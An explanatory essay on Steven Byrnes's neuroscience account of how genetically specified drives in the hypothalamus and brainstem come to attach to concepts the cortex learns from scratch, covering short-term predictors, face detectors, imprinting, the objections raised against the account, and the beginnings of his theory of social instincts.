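# Steven Byrnes on how innate drives attach to learned concepts

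## The problem: genes cannot label what the neocortex learns

People in every culture share some fairly specific feelings, such as a taste for sugar, jealousy and indignation at a cheat. Evolutionary psychologists trace many of these feelings to the genes. But each person has to learn after birth about the things that trigger them, such as a salary, a rival or a broken promise. In a 2019 blog post, Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the non-profit Astera, tried to explain how an inborn reaction comes to attach to a learned idea. He has been revising his explanation ever since.

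The post's main example is the thought "Alice got two cookies and I only got one." This thought exists as a pattern of firing neurons in the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that makes up about three quarters of the human brain by weight. Byrnes gives the pattern an arbitrary number, 7482943, because nothing about it marks it as concerning cookies or unfairness. The pattern is a by-product of one person's learning, and another person would store the same thought in different neurons. Genes can specify in detail the deeper brain circuits that could produce indignation, but those circuits contain no representation of cookies or Alice.

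One quick answer is that the genes wire the two together. They would need to specify which neurons to start the wire from, and no fact about that exists until the person has done the learning. Byrnes later worked through the case of death. Suppose a gene-specified connection ran from the concept of death to the fear circuits. Small children don't have the concept. Some cultures may, for all Byrnes knows, have two concepts where others have one. And even if most people store it in the same millimetre of tissue, the individual neurons will differ. (Byrnes doubts that people have an inborn fear of death in the first place. He uses the case only to show what a direct wire would require.)

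The other quick answer, that the connection is learned, moves the question back a step, to what computes the learning signal and from what information. A learning algorithm improves by comparing its output with something, such as a reward or a supervisory signal, meaning a "correct answer" that arrives after the fact. The tongue can provide a signal for sweetness, but there is no sense organ for unfairness. Some part of the brain would have to detect that the cookie split was unfair in order to teach the rest, and detecting it takes concepts that only the learned part has. Byrnes (2022), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AGI, complains that he can hardly find good discussions of this problem in the neuroscience literature.

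Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. He means the problem of how the right concept, among many unlabelled learned ones, gets connected to the right innate reaction. This is narrower than the usual philosophical question of how symbols get any meaning at all. He thinks a programmer who wants an AI to care about something in particular faces the same difficulty.

### The common cortical algorithm and its caveats

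The puzzle arises only if the neocortex starts without concepts. In 2019 Byrnes based that premise on a theory that the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in the 1970s and that Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and author, later popularised. On this theory, the neocortex consists of roughly 150,000 interconnected copies of one small module, the cortical column, and every copy runs the same algorithm, which Byrnes, following Hawkins, calls the common cortical algorithm. Vision and language therefore use the same algorithm. Visual cortex processes vision because it receives visual signals, and it would learn to control muscles if it had motor nerves coming out of it.

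Byrnes never held this view without qualification. The algorithm's settings seem to vary by region (some areas have denser populations of certain neuron types, and some become fixed early in life), so he expected visual tissue to do motor control somewhat worse than motor cortex does. The genes also specify roughly which regions connect to which. In 2019 Byrnes said he didn't know whether this wiring plan amounted to tens of connections or millions, but he guessed that it contributed little to human intelligence, partly because infants who lose pieces of neocortex can often recover fully. The algorithm also has inductive biases, built-in leanings towards some patterns over others. Byrnes takes these to be low-level and general, such as a tendency to model the world as sequences in time and relations in space. He excludes anything like inborn knowledge of living things or of when to feel guilty.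 He thinks infants learn even object permanence, though he admits this is controversial.

"Blank slate", the phrase the 2019 post applied to the neocortex in its title, is therefore an overstatement, because a slate, unlike the neocortex, has no learning rule. Byrnes now prefers "learning from scratch". A brain region learns from scratch if its first outputs help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. He compares this to an artificial neural network with random initial weights, which outputs garbage until training begins, even if its architecture is elaborate.

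The change of wording also separates two claims that the 2019 post combined: that the whole neocortex runs a single algorithm, and that it starts without usable content. Byrnes points out that 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would still count as learning from scratch. The cookie puzzle depends only on the second claim, because even if every patch learned in its own way, the genes couldn't identify in advance which neurons would come to represent a cookie. Much of the argument over Byrnes's premise is about whether the neocortex is uniform, and the problem would remain even if he turned out to be wrong about that.

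### Learning and Steering Subsystems

In the 2022 series, Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem consists of everything that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex that is important in reward learning), the cerebellum, the hippocampus and some smaller parts. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs circuits that the genes specify and that work from birth. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the human brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10 per cent, so Byrnes puts the Learning Subsystem's share at over 90 per cent. His earlier figure was 96 per cent. He lowered it in July 2024, after deciding that the thalamus and a region called the pallidum did not clearly belong in the Learning Subsystem. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey published later that year of what neuroscience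 might contribute to the safety of AI, still uses the earlier figure.

The 2019 post placed the innate emotional reactions in the amygdala. Byrnes has since added a note that wherever he wrote "amygdala" he should have written "hypothalamus and brainstem". He now considers the amygdala a learning system, part of it belonging with the cortex and part with the striatum. The correction changes which brain regions the genes specify in detail, but the problem remains the same.

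Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (2022) compares the Steering Subsystem to business logic in software. In a tax program, for example, business logic attaches one form for Texas and another for ledgers above half a million dollars. The Steering Subsystem has biological rules, like "when cold, get goosebumps". The innate drives are the rules that make situations rewarding or unpleasant. They act as the reward function does in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward.

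The same chapter illustrates why the two subsystems can't share their parts. A dark blob expanding in a mouse's upper field of view often means that a bird is diving at it, and mice have an inborn circuit that makes them run. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise such blobs, but the genome cannot specify which cortical neurons will do the recognising, so it cannot attach the running-away circuit to them. The inborn reaction starts instead in the superior colliculus, a cruder visual processor in the brainstem. If Byrnes is right, the brain needs both visual systems, though some neuroscience writers cite the duplication as an example of clumsy evolution.

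The scheme resembles the "triune brain", Paul MacLean's discredited picture of a reptile brain with newer layers on top. Byrnes acknowledges the resemblance but rejects MacLean's evolutionary account, because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both subsystems.

### Evidence that the cortex starts without content

Some of the best-known evidence comes from surgery on newborn ferrets. The review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the procedure, which Sur developed in ferrets and Frost in hamsters. The surgeon destroys the upper layers of the superior colliculus, where many fibres from the eye normally end, and cuts the pathway that carries sound to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the retina then grow into the vacant auditory relay, and visual signals reach the auditory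 cortex. The 2023 review *Against cortical reorganisation* recounts a follow-up experiment in which researchers trained such ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The animals still recognised the lights as visual after the researchers destroyed the ordinary visual relay, which left them relying mainly on the rewired route. They lost this ability when the researchers then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

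So auditory cortex was processing visual input. According to the 2023 review, however, noticing a light is simple signal detection, and the behavioural test did not require orientation selectivity, the sensitivity to the tilt of edges that is typical of visual cortex. This is consistent with Byrnes's hypothesis, which more or less predicts a generic computation on a new input. But the task was too easy to show that auditory cortex can learn everything visual cortex learns. The experiment also involved two primary sensory areas, not the areas that represent abstract concepts such as a fair share.

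The newer evidence comes from cell atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort neurons into types by the genes they express. The atlases found thousands of distinct populations across the brain, with the greatest diversity in the brainstem, the hypothalamus, the thalamus and the pallidum. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be the most varied region, and Richard Masland estimated that it had as many as 1,000 types. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum hold far more neurons but largely repeat the same types with modest local variation. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, describe the contrast with power laws, in which the number of types grows with the number of neurons N as N^a. In the learning regions a is below 1, so a region with twice the neurons has less than twice the types. In the steering regions a is above 1, so the number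 of types grows faster than the number of neurons. They argue that a learning algorithm gains capacity from more copies of the same parts, while each innate reaction needs its own parts.

Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem idea and thank him for help with the writing, so their preprint is not independent support for the theory. The atlas data don't depend on him and fit his division well. But they catalogue cell types, while the premise is about what the connections between cells contain before any learning. A cortex built from a few repeated cell types could still start with useful wiring.

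Byrnes has an argument about the wiring itself. The human cerebellum has some 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in a great many combinations, and a genome of under a gigabyte could hardly dictate each connection. In fruit flies, genetically identical animals differ in the wiring of the equivalent cells. If the mixing is random at that small scale, the cells downstream can make use of it only by learning. He extends the argument to the cortex, and there a reader versed in neuroscience pushed back. Neurons in the visual cortex of animals whose eyelids researchers had sewn shut, and which had never seen anything, still respond selectively to tilted edges. Byrnes's chapter does leave room for this: learning can begin in the womb, and waves of spontaneous activity in the retina may serve as practice data. That may be right. It also makes the hypothesis harder to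 test, because competence at birth no longer counts against it unless someone can rule out learning before birth. (The reader accepted in the end that a program that learns from scratch could arrive at a state much like the brain's, and doubted only that evolution would forgo the head start.)

### Objections from modularity

Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate* (2002) presents the opposing view to a general audience, arguing that human instincts and mental habits are many and specific. The fifth chapter collects the evidence against a general-purpose cortex, and the book ends with the anthropologist Donald Brown's long list of behaviours found in every known culture. Pinker, like some others, also treats language as a different and harder kind of task than seeing, because it needs symbols, composition and recursion.

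Byrnes accepts that people have most of the proposed instincts, though one reader of the 2019 post did not, and noted that Brown's list has drawn heavy criticism since 1991. Byrnes rejects the inference from "people have this instinct" to "the cortex contains it", because the Steering Subsystem could do the innate part. He argues that vision needs the same machinery as language. A sheet of paper belongs to a notebook much as a prepositional phrase belongs to a noun phrase, and an object partly hidden behind another is like a sentence with an interjection in the middle. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't show that one algorithm handles both. It is harder for him to explain how groups of children can invent a grammatical language, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. He guesses that grammar looks the way it does because languages adapt to whatever structures the cortical algorithm handles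 easily, perhaps with some special tuning in the language areas.

Neuroscientists have not settled the uniformity question. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, wrote that after nearly four decades there was still no consensus on whether a single repeated cortical circuit exists. They also listed ten kinds of computation, from gain control to variable binding, that they thought called for different machinery. Byrnes went through the list in a 2020 post, sketched how one algorithm might manage each item, and was not persuaded. He has since added a warning that the post contains mistakes and confusions.

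A reader of the 2019 post with training in linguistics defended the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea of modules, which are automatic, largely inherited units that each do one job. People can lose the ability to recognise faces, or one aspect of language, while the rest of the mind works normally, and some are born with such a deficit. Byrnes replied that the modules might each run the same algorithm on different inputs, with the innate wiring plan determining which region gets which input. The reader objected that the language module and general perception process the same sound differently, since one searches it for words and the other works out where it came from. In adults, this difference doesn't settle the question, because two copies of one algorithm with different training would also process the sound differently. Inborn deficits are better evidence for the reader's view, although a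 fault in a region's settings or wiring could also produce them.

Another reader raised the more awkward possibility that patches of cortex might look the same under the microscope but compute quite different things. The analogy was to circuits that engineers designed by simulated evolution on reconfigurable chips, some of which exploited barely noticeable physical quirks of the hardware. Byrnes doubted this for three reasons. First, regions with different jobs should have come to look different over millions of years. Second, a module that predicts its inputs and plans for reward is very specific and links up with copies of itself, and he couldn't see how some other computation would fit into the system. Third, he felt that he roughly understood the algorithm and how it explained human thought, though he conceded that this feeling was "probably just the Dunning-Kruger talking". The first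 reason has some weight. Byrnes left himself a way out of the second by adding that if a piece of neocortex did turn out to compute something else, he would stop counting it as neocortex for his purposes. The cell atlases don't settle the matter either, because they record what the cells are like, not what they compute.

### The objection from heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, used behaviour genetics to challenge the premise in 2022. He was criticising shard theory, an account of human values by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner that assumes most brain circuits learn from scratch. (Byrnes believes they took much of this from his own chapter.) Behaviour geneticists measure heritability, the share of the variation between people in a population that genetic differences account for. Miller cited a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs,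 in which the average heritability was 0.49. The heritability of political values is about 0.4, and religious and moral values are heritable too. Miller argued that if genes supplied only a few crude drives and the rest came from experience, genetic influence should fade as people age. But heritability estimates for intelligence rise from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. He also thought the argument that genes cannot access learned concepts would rule out too much, since genes build spines and retinas without access to finished ones.

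The point about retinas is easier to answer, because a retina grows in a predictable place from predictable cells, unlike the neurons that will one day store the idea of death. Byrnes accepts the twin studies, and in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023) he argues that lifelong learning from scratch should make personality heritable. People inherit different innate drives, and each person gradually settles into the ways of thinking and living that those drives reward. Parents have little power over this because they can't see inside a child's head. A child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding might get that reward 3,000 times a day, but be praised only a few times a day, for behaviour that may only look obedient. Adults have met more people and ideas than children have, so they have had more chances to find what suits them, which would explain why heritability rises with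 age. Miller also pointed to brain-imaging studies that find genetic influence throughout the cortex. Byrnes agreed that the large-scale wiring is innate and replied that he claims randomness only at the fine scale.

Byrnes has the stronger argument on the statistics. Heritability measures how closely differences between people track differences in their genes, but not how the genes produce those differences. The genes' effects need not even start in the brain. A commenter on the 2023 post observed that someone born small and weak has more to fear from aggressive people and may learn to be more anxious. But compatibility with the twin data is only weak support for Byrnes's account. His own example is a child whose innate drives make authoritarian politics appealing, but who discovers this only after encountering the arguments as an adult. He doesn't know what sort of innate drive could do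 that, and calls it an important open question.

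## Six ways an instinct can reach a learned concept

The 2019 post lists seven mechanisms that could give people the same instincts. Byrnes called the last, in which people read other people's feelings through their own, "wild speculation". The other six rely on more familiar biology and differ mainly in how much the genes must specify rather than leave to learning.

### Direct wiring

Liking sweet things requires no learned concept. Byrnes believes that nerve signals from the taste buds go both to the cortex, which builds the taste into its world-model, and to deeper regions that produce good feelings. The genes specify the receptor, the reaction and the connection between them.

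A directly wired reaction can still be elaborate. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), a chapter of Byrnes's series, gives the example of a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that respond to undernourishment. They produce hunger, make food rewarding, slow growth, and reduce fertility and sensitivity to pain.

It is less clear how much behaviour the genes can wire up this way. In the comments on another chapter, *The short-term predictor* (2022), a reader pointed to newborn opossums, which climb into the mother's pouch and latch on to one of 13 teats after a gestation of 11 to 13 days. The reader thought this was too complicated for a reflex and too early for learning, and suggested that the learning circuits might start out with some useful settings. Byrnes replied that infant rats without a cortex seem to suckle normally, according to a 1982 study, and that an animal might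 find a nipple by following a smell and turning at random when it hits an obstacle. The study shows that suckling doesn't need a cortex, but the rats still had other parts of the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes granted that useful starting settings would make "learning from scratch" strictly false, but he thought little else would change, because the genes still couldn't rely on what any given neuron would come to mean.

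Direct wiring works only for things that the senses or the body report in the same form in everyone. Chocolate already falls outside it.

### Learning supervised by older brain regions

On Byrnes's account, people like chocolate because they have eaten it and it was sweet. The innate response to sweetness trains the brain to label the learned concept of chocolate "sweet". Byrnes described this mechanism only vaguely in the 2019 post, but his 2022 series specifies it as a short-term predictor, a small supervised learner that forecasts a single innate reaction.

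The predictor has three connections. Its context is a large bundle of signals, many of them from the world-model and most of them irrelevant. Its output is the forecast, for example of how much saliva the mouth is about to need. The supervisory signal arrives a fraction of a second later and gives the correct answer. The predictor then computes

error = supervisory signal − forecast

and adjusts the synapses from whichever context lines were active, in proportion to the error.

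Suppose a child eats chocolate for the first few times, and the true signal is 1 each time. With a learning rate of 0.5, each update removes half of the remaining error:

| Tasting | Forecast before | True signal | Error | Forecast after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

If the fourth brown square turns out to be soap, the true signal is 0, the error is −0.875, and the forecast drops to about 0.44. A real predictor spreads these corrections over many context lines. The neurons that represent chocolate are active when sweetness follows, so their synapses gain strength. Neurons that represent the kitchen table are active just as often when nothing sweet follows, so they end up with little influence. The predictor thus learns which concepts should drive the forecast, without any gene having to identify the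 chocolate neurons. The genes specify the reaction, the wire that carries the forecast to it and the wire that carries the correction back.

Byrnes expects evolution to have used supervised learning wherever a correct answer is available, because it is faster than learning from reward. A reward signal indicates that the learner did badly, but not what it should have done instead.

The predictor becomes part of an instinct because its output goes to the Steering Subsystem, which can act on the forecast before the true signal arrives. In what Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode", the innate circuit produces the predicted reaction as long as it has no better information, so a forecast of salivation makes the mouth water. The thought of chocolate can then trigger an innate response even when there is no chocolate in the room.

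This raises the question of what stops the loop from confirming itself forever. In defer mode the Steering Subsystem returns the forecast as its own supervisory signal, so if nothing else changes the error is zero and the predictor learns nothing. Correction comes from what Byrnes calls overrides. If food arrives and the mouth is dry, the innate circuit demands saliva whatever the forecast was, and if saliva has been flowing for a long time and no food has come, it shuts the flow off. Either event produces a real error. When the context does change, each new forecast corrects the one just before it, and the expectation spreads backwards from the taste to the wrapper to the plan of going to the shop. (Machine-learning researchers will recognise a relative of temporal-difference learning, a standard way of predicting rewards that lie some way off.)

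Byrnes explains a story by the psychotherapist David Burns this way. As a schoolboy afraid of heights, Burns stood terrified at the top of a ladder for about 15 minutes, until the fear suddenly went away for good. Byrnes thinks an innate circuit finally overrode the prediction of danger, and that this retrained the predictor. He admits that this explanation is speculative.

The best anatomical evidence for such circuits comes from fruit flies. *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies*, an earlier post by Byrnes, describes the fly's mushroom body, where one layer of cells mixes odour signals into about a thousand patterns and a set of output neurons learns from them. Nearly every output neuron has its own dopamine signal to correct it. One output neuron triggers an alerting response to smells, and its dopamine signal in effect means "no alarm was needed", so the fly stops reacting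 to smells it has met before. Byrnes calls his evidence for the same arrangement in mammals indirect, and he doesn't know whether the dopamine carries the correct answer or the error. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* reports that when researchers stimulated a class of neurons in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, dopamine neurons fired a burst and then fell quiet. This response approximately subtracts what just happened from what is happening now, which gives an error signal for reward in general. Byrnes's theory also needs dozens or hundreds of separate signals for reactions like salivating and freezing, and the experiment provides no evidence about those.

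Research on taste aversion also supports the division of labour. In 1966 John Garcia and colleagues reported that rats readily link flavours with illness, and lights and noises with electric shock, but not the other way round. Many psychologists concluded that evolution had built a special learning mechanism for each danger. Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020), in *Sinking In*, argue that this conclusion has not held up. Rats do learn to avoid a flavour paired with shock if the interval between the two is longer, and they can link cues other than flavours with illness. They give up a flavour equally fast whether it is followed by an injection that causes nausea or one that causes pain, but they make disgusted faces at the flavour after nausea and freeze after pain. Heyes and colleagues infer that evolution has mostly specialised perception, attention, motivation and movement, and has left the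 central learning process general. These results are consistent with separate predictors that each accept any context and drive one innate reaction, but they don't show that such predictors exist, because a single general learner with several outputs would produce the same behaviour.

### The same world and the same culture

Some human universals may need no instinct. Preschool children say that a dog altered to look like a cat is still a dog, but that a toy boat recut as a toy car is now a car. Pinker treats this distinction as part of an inborn intuitive biology. Byrnes thinks everyone's cortex could arrive at it independently by running the same innate learning algorithm on the same kinds of plants and animals. He also counts the human body as part of the shared world that people learn from. People tend to match the made-up word "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a round one, and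 he speculates that this is because sharp objects and sharp noises are both innately unpleasant.

Fire is an even simpler case, because people learn about it from one another. The genes only need to make this kind of learning possible, though that is itself a substantial requirement.

These two mechanisms can explain why people everywhere have a concept of fire or of living things, but neither attaches a feeling to those concepts. The fear of fire still has to come from something like a burn and a predictor that learns from it.

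### A crude detector that trains the cortex

Sweetness can easily guide learning because the tongue detects it directly, but many useful reactions first need a detector built by the genes. Byrnes's main example is babies' interest in faces, which he explains using the developmental psychologist Mark Johnson's "two-process theory". In this theory, an innate visual circuit below the cortex detects three blobs placed like the eyes and mouth of a blurry face and directs the baby's attention to them. Over the following months, the cortex learns what faces actually look like.

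The theory grew out of experiments on babies with almost no experience of seeing. In 1975 Goren, Sarty and Wu moved head-shaped boards in front of 40 newborns whose median age was nine minutes. The babies' eyes and heads followed a schematic face further than they followed a face with scrambled features or a blank outline. Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1991 with babies in their first hour and again found a preference for the face, which faded in the second month. Newborns also seemed to find three well-placed blobs about as interesting as a face, while babies a few months older preferred the face. Johnson's explanation is that the newborn's response and the older baby's come from different circuits. (A reader of Byrnes's series pointed to a 2017 study that tested for a similar preference before birth by shining patterns of light through the mother's abdomen. It reported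 one, though other researchers have criticised the methods.)

Some psychologists think newborns look at faces only because they prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half. This would count against an inborn concept of a face, but it hardly affects Byrnes's account, which requires only a detector that responds mostly to faces in a baby's usual surroundings. He is less sure where the detector is. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he favours the superior colliculus but allows that a neighbouring structure may do some or all of the detecting, and he criticises the methods of some studies on the subject. The May 2026 version keeps the basic design, with crude visual detectors below the cortex and supervised learning in the amygdala.

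If the cortex learns about faces only by seeing them, an animal that never sees one should lack the specialised face areas that brain scans find in adults. Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues tested this in 2017 with three monkeys they had raised by hand while wearing welding masks. The monkeys' brains developed areas that responded to hands, but none that responded specifically to faces, as the learning half of the theory predicts. The innate half predicts that an inborn detector would draw their eyes to faces, but when the monkeys finally saw pictures of faces, they looked more at the hands. The detector's influence may have faded by then, as it seems to in human babies, but an earlier experiment is evidence against this explanation. In 2008 Yoichi Sugita reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces for 6 to 24 months did prefer pictures of faces to pictures of other objects, and could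 tell individual faces apart. Both experiments suggest that exposure shapes face perception, but their results conflict on whether the innate preference survives without it.

People blind from birth pose a different problem. Ratan Murty, Kanwisher and colleagues reported in 2020 that when such people felt 3D-printed faces, the usual face area of the cortex responded more strongly than it did to other objects. A visual template can't have trained that area, since no image ever reached it. This weakens the specific claim that a three-blob detector is the teacher, because other teachers must at least be able to do the job. But the finding doesn't show that the cortex contains a face concept before learning, since blind people have touched faces and heard many voices. Ratan Murty and colleagues suggest that long-range connections help determine where the face area forms, and Byrnes already accepts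 that genes lay down connections on that scale.

The idea of a crude teacher also applies beyond Johnson's work on faces. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which the innate cue is one object setting another in motion. The object causing the motion is usually a hand, so the cue provides labels for learning what hands look like. Since people tend to look at what their hands are doing, the model can then learn to tell where someone is looking. This shows that such a sequence can work, but not that infants go through it. Asterisk, which is sympathetic to Byrnes, calls his wider theory "far from validated in its details".

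### Time windows

A gosling needs to follow its own mother, but a crude detector for "goose-like thing" can't distinguish her from other geese, so the instinct also relies on timing. The gosling imprints on a large object it sees soon after hatching, which in nature is almost always its mother. In experiments, goslings imprint on a person, a boot or a box instead.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes describes how a gosling imprints. It hatches with a short-term predictor reserved for "mother" and biased towards visual context. During the critical period, 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a simple detector in the optic tectum (the bird's version of the superior colliculus) fires when something roughly mother-like is in view. This supervisory signal trains the predictor to give a high output for whatever the gosling is seeing then. After this period, the Steering Subsystem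 always sends the predictor an error of zero, so the learned appearance stops changing. The predictor's output still goes to circuits that reward the gosling for being near the imprinted object and for planning to get near it. The genes specify the detector, the connections and the timing of the critical period, but nothing about the particular goose the gosling imprints on.

Byrnes says he knows little about geese and offers this as an exercise. But there is good evidence in chicks for the underlying split between an innate pull and a learned preference. In experiments in the 1980s, Gabriel Horn and Brian McCabe found that damage to one region of the forebrain badly weakened chicks' preference for a box they had imprinted on, but had much less effect on chicks that had imprinted on a stuffed hen. According to a reader of the chapter, studies going back to Eckhard Hess found that goslings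 imprint more strongly the more they have to run after the object. To explain this, Byrnes's sketch would need some way for effort to raise the learning rate.

Another reader made the more serious objection that the rest of the brain keeps learning after the predictor stops. If the neurons that represented "mother" on the first day come to represent something else, the frozen predictor will be getting its input from the wrong cells, and its accuracy should decay. Byrnes agreed that this could happen, but thought it might not be a problem in practice, since new learning erases old learning much less in brains than in artificial networks. He considered keeping the predictor up to date with a rule that trains it towards 100 per cent confidence whenever it is more than 95 per cent confident that the mother is present. The predictor might then track the mother as the representations shift, or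 it might gradually learn to respond to noise, because after the critical period it has no independent signal to correct its errors. He also suggested that the mechanism only has to last until adolescence, when the goose could switch to preferring whichever geese are most familiar.

Another commenter correctly observed that mother geese hardly change in appearance, but the objection was mainly about change inside the gosling's brain. That objection remains unanswered, and it matters more for an instinct that has to last a lifetime than for one that lasts only until the bird can look after itself. Byrnes thinks the Westermarck effect, a lack of sexual interest between people who grew up together, might work through a similar window. If so, the effect has to persist through decades of learning.

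### What the genes cannot specify directly

Alex Turner, the co-originator of shard theory, argued in 2022 that the genome can't directly make people afraid of death, because it can't locate the concept. He thought it also can't specify a circuit that detects being cheated, somebody's higher status, or money already sunk into a project. The genome can use signals with fixed addresses, such as those from the retina, so he had no objection to an innate detector for cute faces.

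Turner considered whether everyone's concept of a person might end up in roughly the same place relative to other areas, so that genes could direct an instinct there. He rejected this because people blind from birth have a very different cortical layout and still care about other people. The touch experiments weaken that objection a little, since at least one area turned out to be where it is in sighted people. But finding the right area still wouldn't identify the right neurons. Turner raised his estimate of the chance that the genome accesses several such mental events from 3 per cent in August 2022 to 30 per cent in October 2024. By then, researchers had developed gradient routing, a way of confining what an artificial network learns about a topic to a chosen part of the network. He thought it possible that the genome does something similar.

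Even if Turner is right about direct specification, many instincts can reach learned concepts indirectly. Fear of death, if it is an instinct, must develop without a supervisory signal from one's own death. It could come from things associated with death that set off innate alarms, such as pain, choking and falling. A predictor trained on these would respond to the idea of dying once a child had learned to associate them with it. If so, people should dread a violent death more than a painless one, and people with unusual early experiences should differ in what frightens them about death.

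Time windows combined with crude detectors could plausibly explain attachment to family, and the mistakes people make support this. A reader of Byrnes's chapter remarked that puppies and baby rabbits easily trigger people's feeling of "my kid", which would be odd if genes could refer to the concept of one's own child. People may want power without having a dedicated instinct for it, because money and influence lead to so many innately pleasant things. These mechanisms don't explain biases such as the sunk-cost fallacy well, because such biases are habits of reasoning more than feelings attached to a concept. If they have a genetic source, it is more likely to be the learning algorithm itself.

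The six mechanisms are not enough to explain instincts about status and fairness. Indignation at Alice's second cookie depends on how pleased Alice is, and none of the six gives the Steering Subsystem a signal for what somebody else is feeling.

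## Social instincts: reading other people's feelings

In Byrnes's seventh mechanism, the missing signal comes from a person's own feelings. The 2019 post describes three steps. First, a baby's neocortex learns to predict the baby's own emotions, and two-way connections form between the neurons that make these predictions and the innate circuits. Second, the neocortex starts using the same model to predict other people's emotions, because it works for them too. When the model predicts that someone else is angry, the connections from the first step carry some of that prediction to the innate circuits. Third, the brain somehow learns to tell the two uses apart, so that being angry and knowing that someone else is angry can have different effects.

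This gives an answer to the cookie puzzle. The innate circuits receive a forecast that one cookie is coming and a signal that Alice is even happier. A rule specified by genes can trigger jealousy and indignation in response to that combination. The neocortex then gradually learns a concept of fairness, using the reaction as a supervisory signal.

Byrnes has since come to doubt that envy is a social instinct. Seeing Sally with a juice box makes a child think of juice they can't have, and an empty shelf in a shop might cause the same frustration. If so, part of the reaction to Alice's second cookie requires no information about Alice's feelings. Indignation is harder to explain this way, because an empty shelf doesn't make people feel cheated.

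### Why the signal should fade

Most of the difficulty was in the third step, where the word "somehow" stood in for an explanation. In *Inner alignment in the brain* (2020), Byrnes proposed that the innate circuits reward the neocortex for starting a bodily reaction before they call for it. The neocortex would then produce a faint version of the spider reaction whenever it expected, remembered or imagined a spider, or imagined someone else meeting one. The innate circuits could use these bodily changes as evidence of what the neocortex was doing. But Byrnes couldn't explain how they would distinguish a memory from a simulation of another person, and he wondered whether they did. He speculated that a single rule might produce jealousy when the better outcome belongs to someone else and loss aversion when it belongs to the past. In 2021 he added notes saying that the reward rule was wrong and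 that he no longer proposed that the neocortex changes hormones directly.

By 2022 Byrnes had replaced that rule with short-term predictors. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives the example of a predictor in a person's brain that has learned to forecast a cringe when that person gets punched in the stomach. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates some of the same neurons as "my stomach is getting punched", so it produces a weaker forecast of the same reaction. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, a brief, involuntary signal of a feeling set off by thinking of someone else who seems to have it. (Until July 2024 he called it a "little glimpse of empathy".) Ordinary empathy lasts longer, often takes effort, and makes a person's own feelings match the other's. A transient simulation can lead to kindness or cruelty, since simulating a rival's misery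 may produce schadenfreude.

A small calculation, which is not Byrnes's own, shows why the signal should disappear. Suppose a linear predictor of "cringe" has three inputs, "punch", "me" and "him", and all three weights start at zero. It learns from its owner's punches until "punch" and "me" each weigh 0.5, so that together they forecast 1. "He is punched" activates "punch" and "him", and the forecast is 0.5. But the observer's own stomach is unharmed, so the true signal is 0. If learning continues at a rate of 0.25, each active weight changes by a quarter of the error:

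| Punch to him | Forecast before | Error | Weight of "punch" after | Weight of "him" after | Forecast after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.3125 | −0.1875 | 0.125 |

The predictor doesn't have to lose what it learned about punches. Further punches to the observer will restore the forecast for "me", while "him" will come to cancel the effect of "punch". Both thoughts still include the concept "punch", but only the thought about "me" makes the observer cringe.

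Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). He argues that the brain represents an experience similarly whether it is one's own or someone else's, so a learned estimate of reward will generalize from oneself to others without any special mechanism. Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that tofu and feta also look alike, but nobody goes on liking feta because they like tofu, since the first bite corrects the mistake. A reader defended Millidge by pointing out that a child depends on other people, so their well-being does predict the child's own. Byrnes answered that people drop many childhood habits when their circumstances change, and that teenagers are notorious for ignoring their parents' well-being while they still depend on it.

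If the reader is right, the true signal in the calculation would not always be 0. But a child who learned this way would care about others only as far as they were useful. Byrnes's objection still applies to any predictor that keeps learning from cases where the other person's pain does not harm the observer. To explain lasting empathy, a theory of this kind therefore needs a mechanism that controls when the predictor learns. In the 2022 chapter, Byrnes suggested that the Steering Subsystem could withhold the error signal during an empathetic simulation, if it could identify one. In an April 2024 post, he tried to use spatial attention to identify these simulations, but he later called the post wrong.

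### The four ingredients

The current solution, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, begins with innate detectors of other people. Besides the face detector, Byrnes expects detectors for voices, touch, smell and the way people walk. He is confident that something like this exists, because nearly all animals have innate behaviour directed only at their own species, such as mating and parenting. In the 2024 version, the detectors switched on a flag called "thinking of a conspecific", meaning a member of the same species. The May 2026 version calls it the "social attention reflex", which is a better name because it mainly redirects attention.

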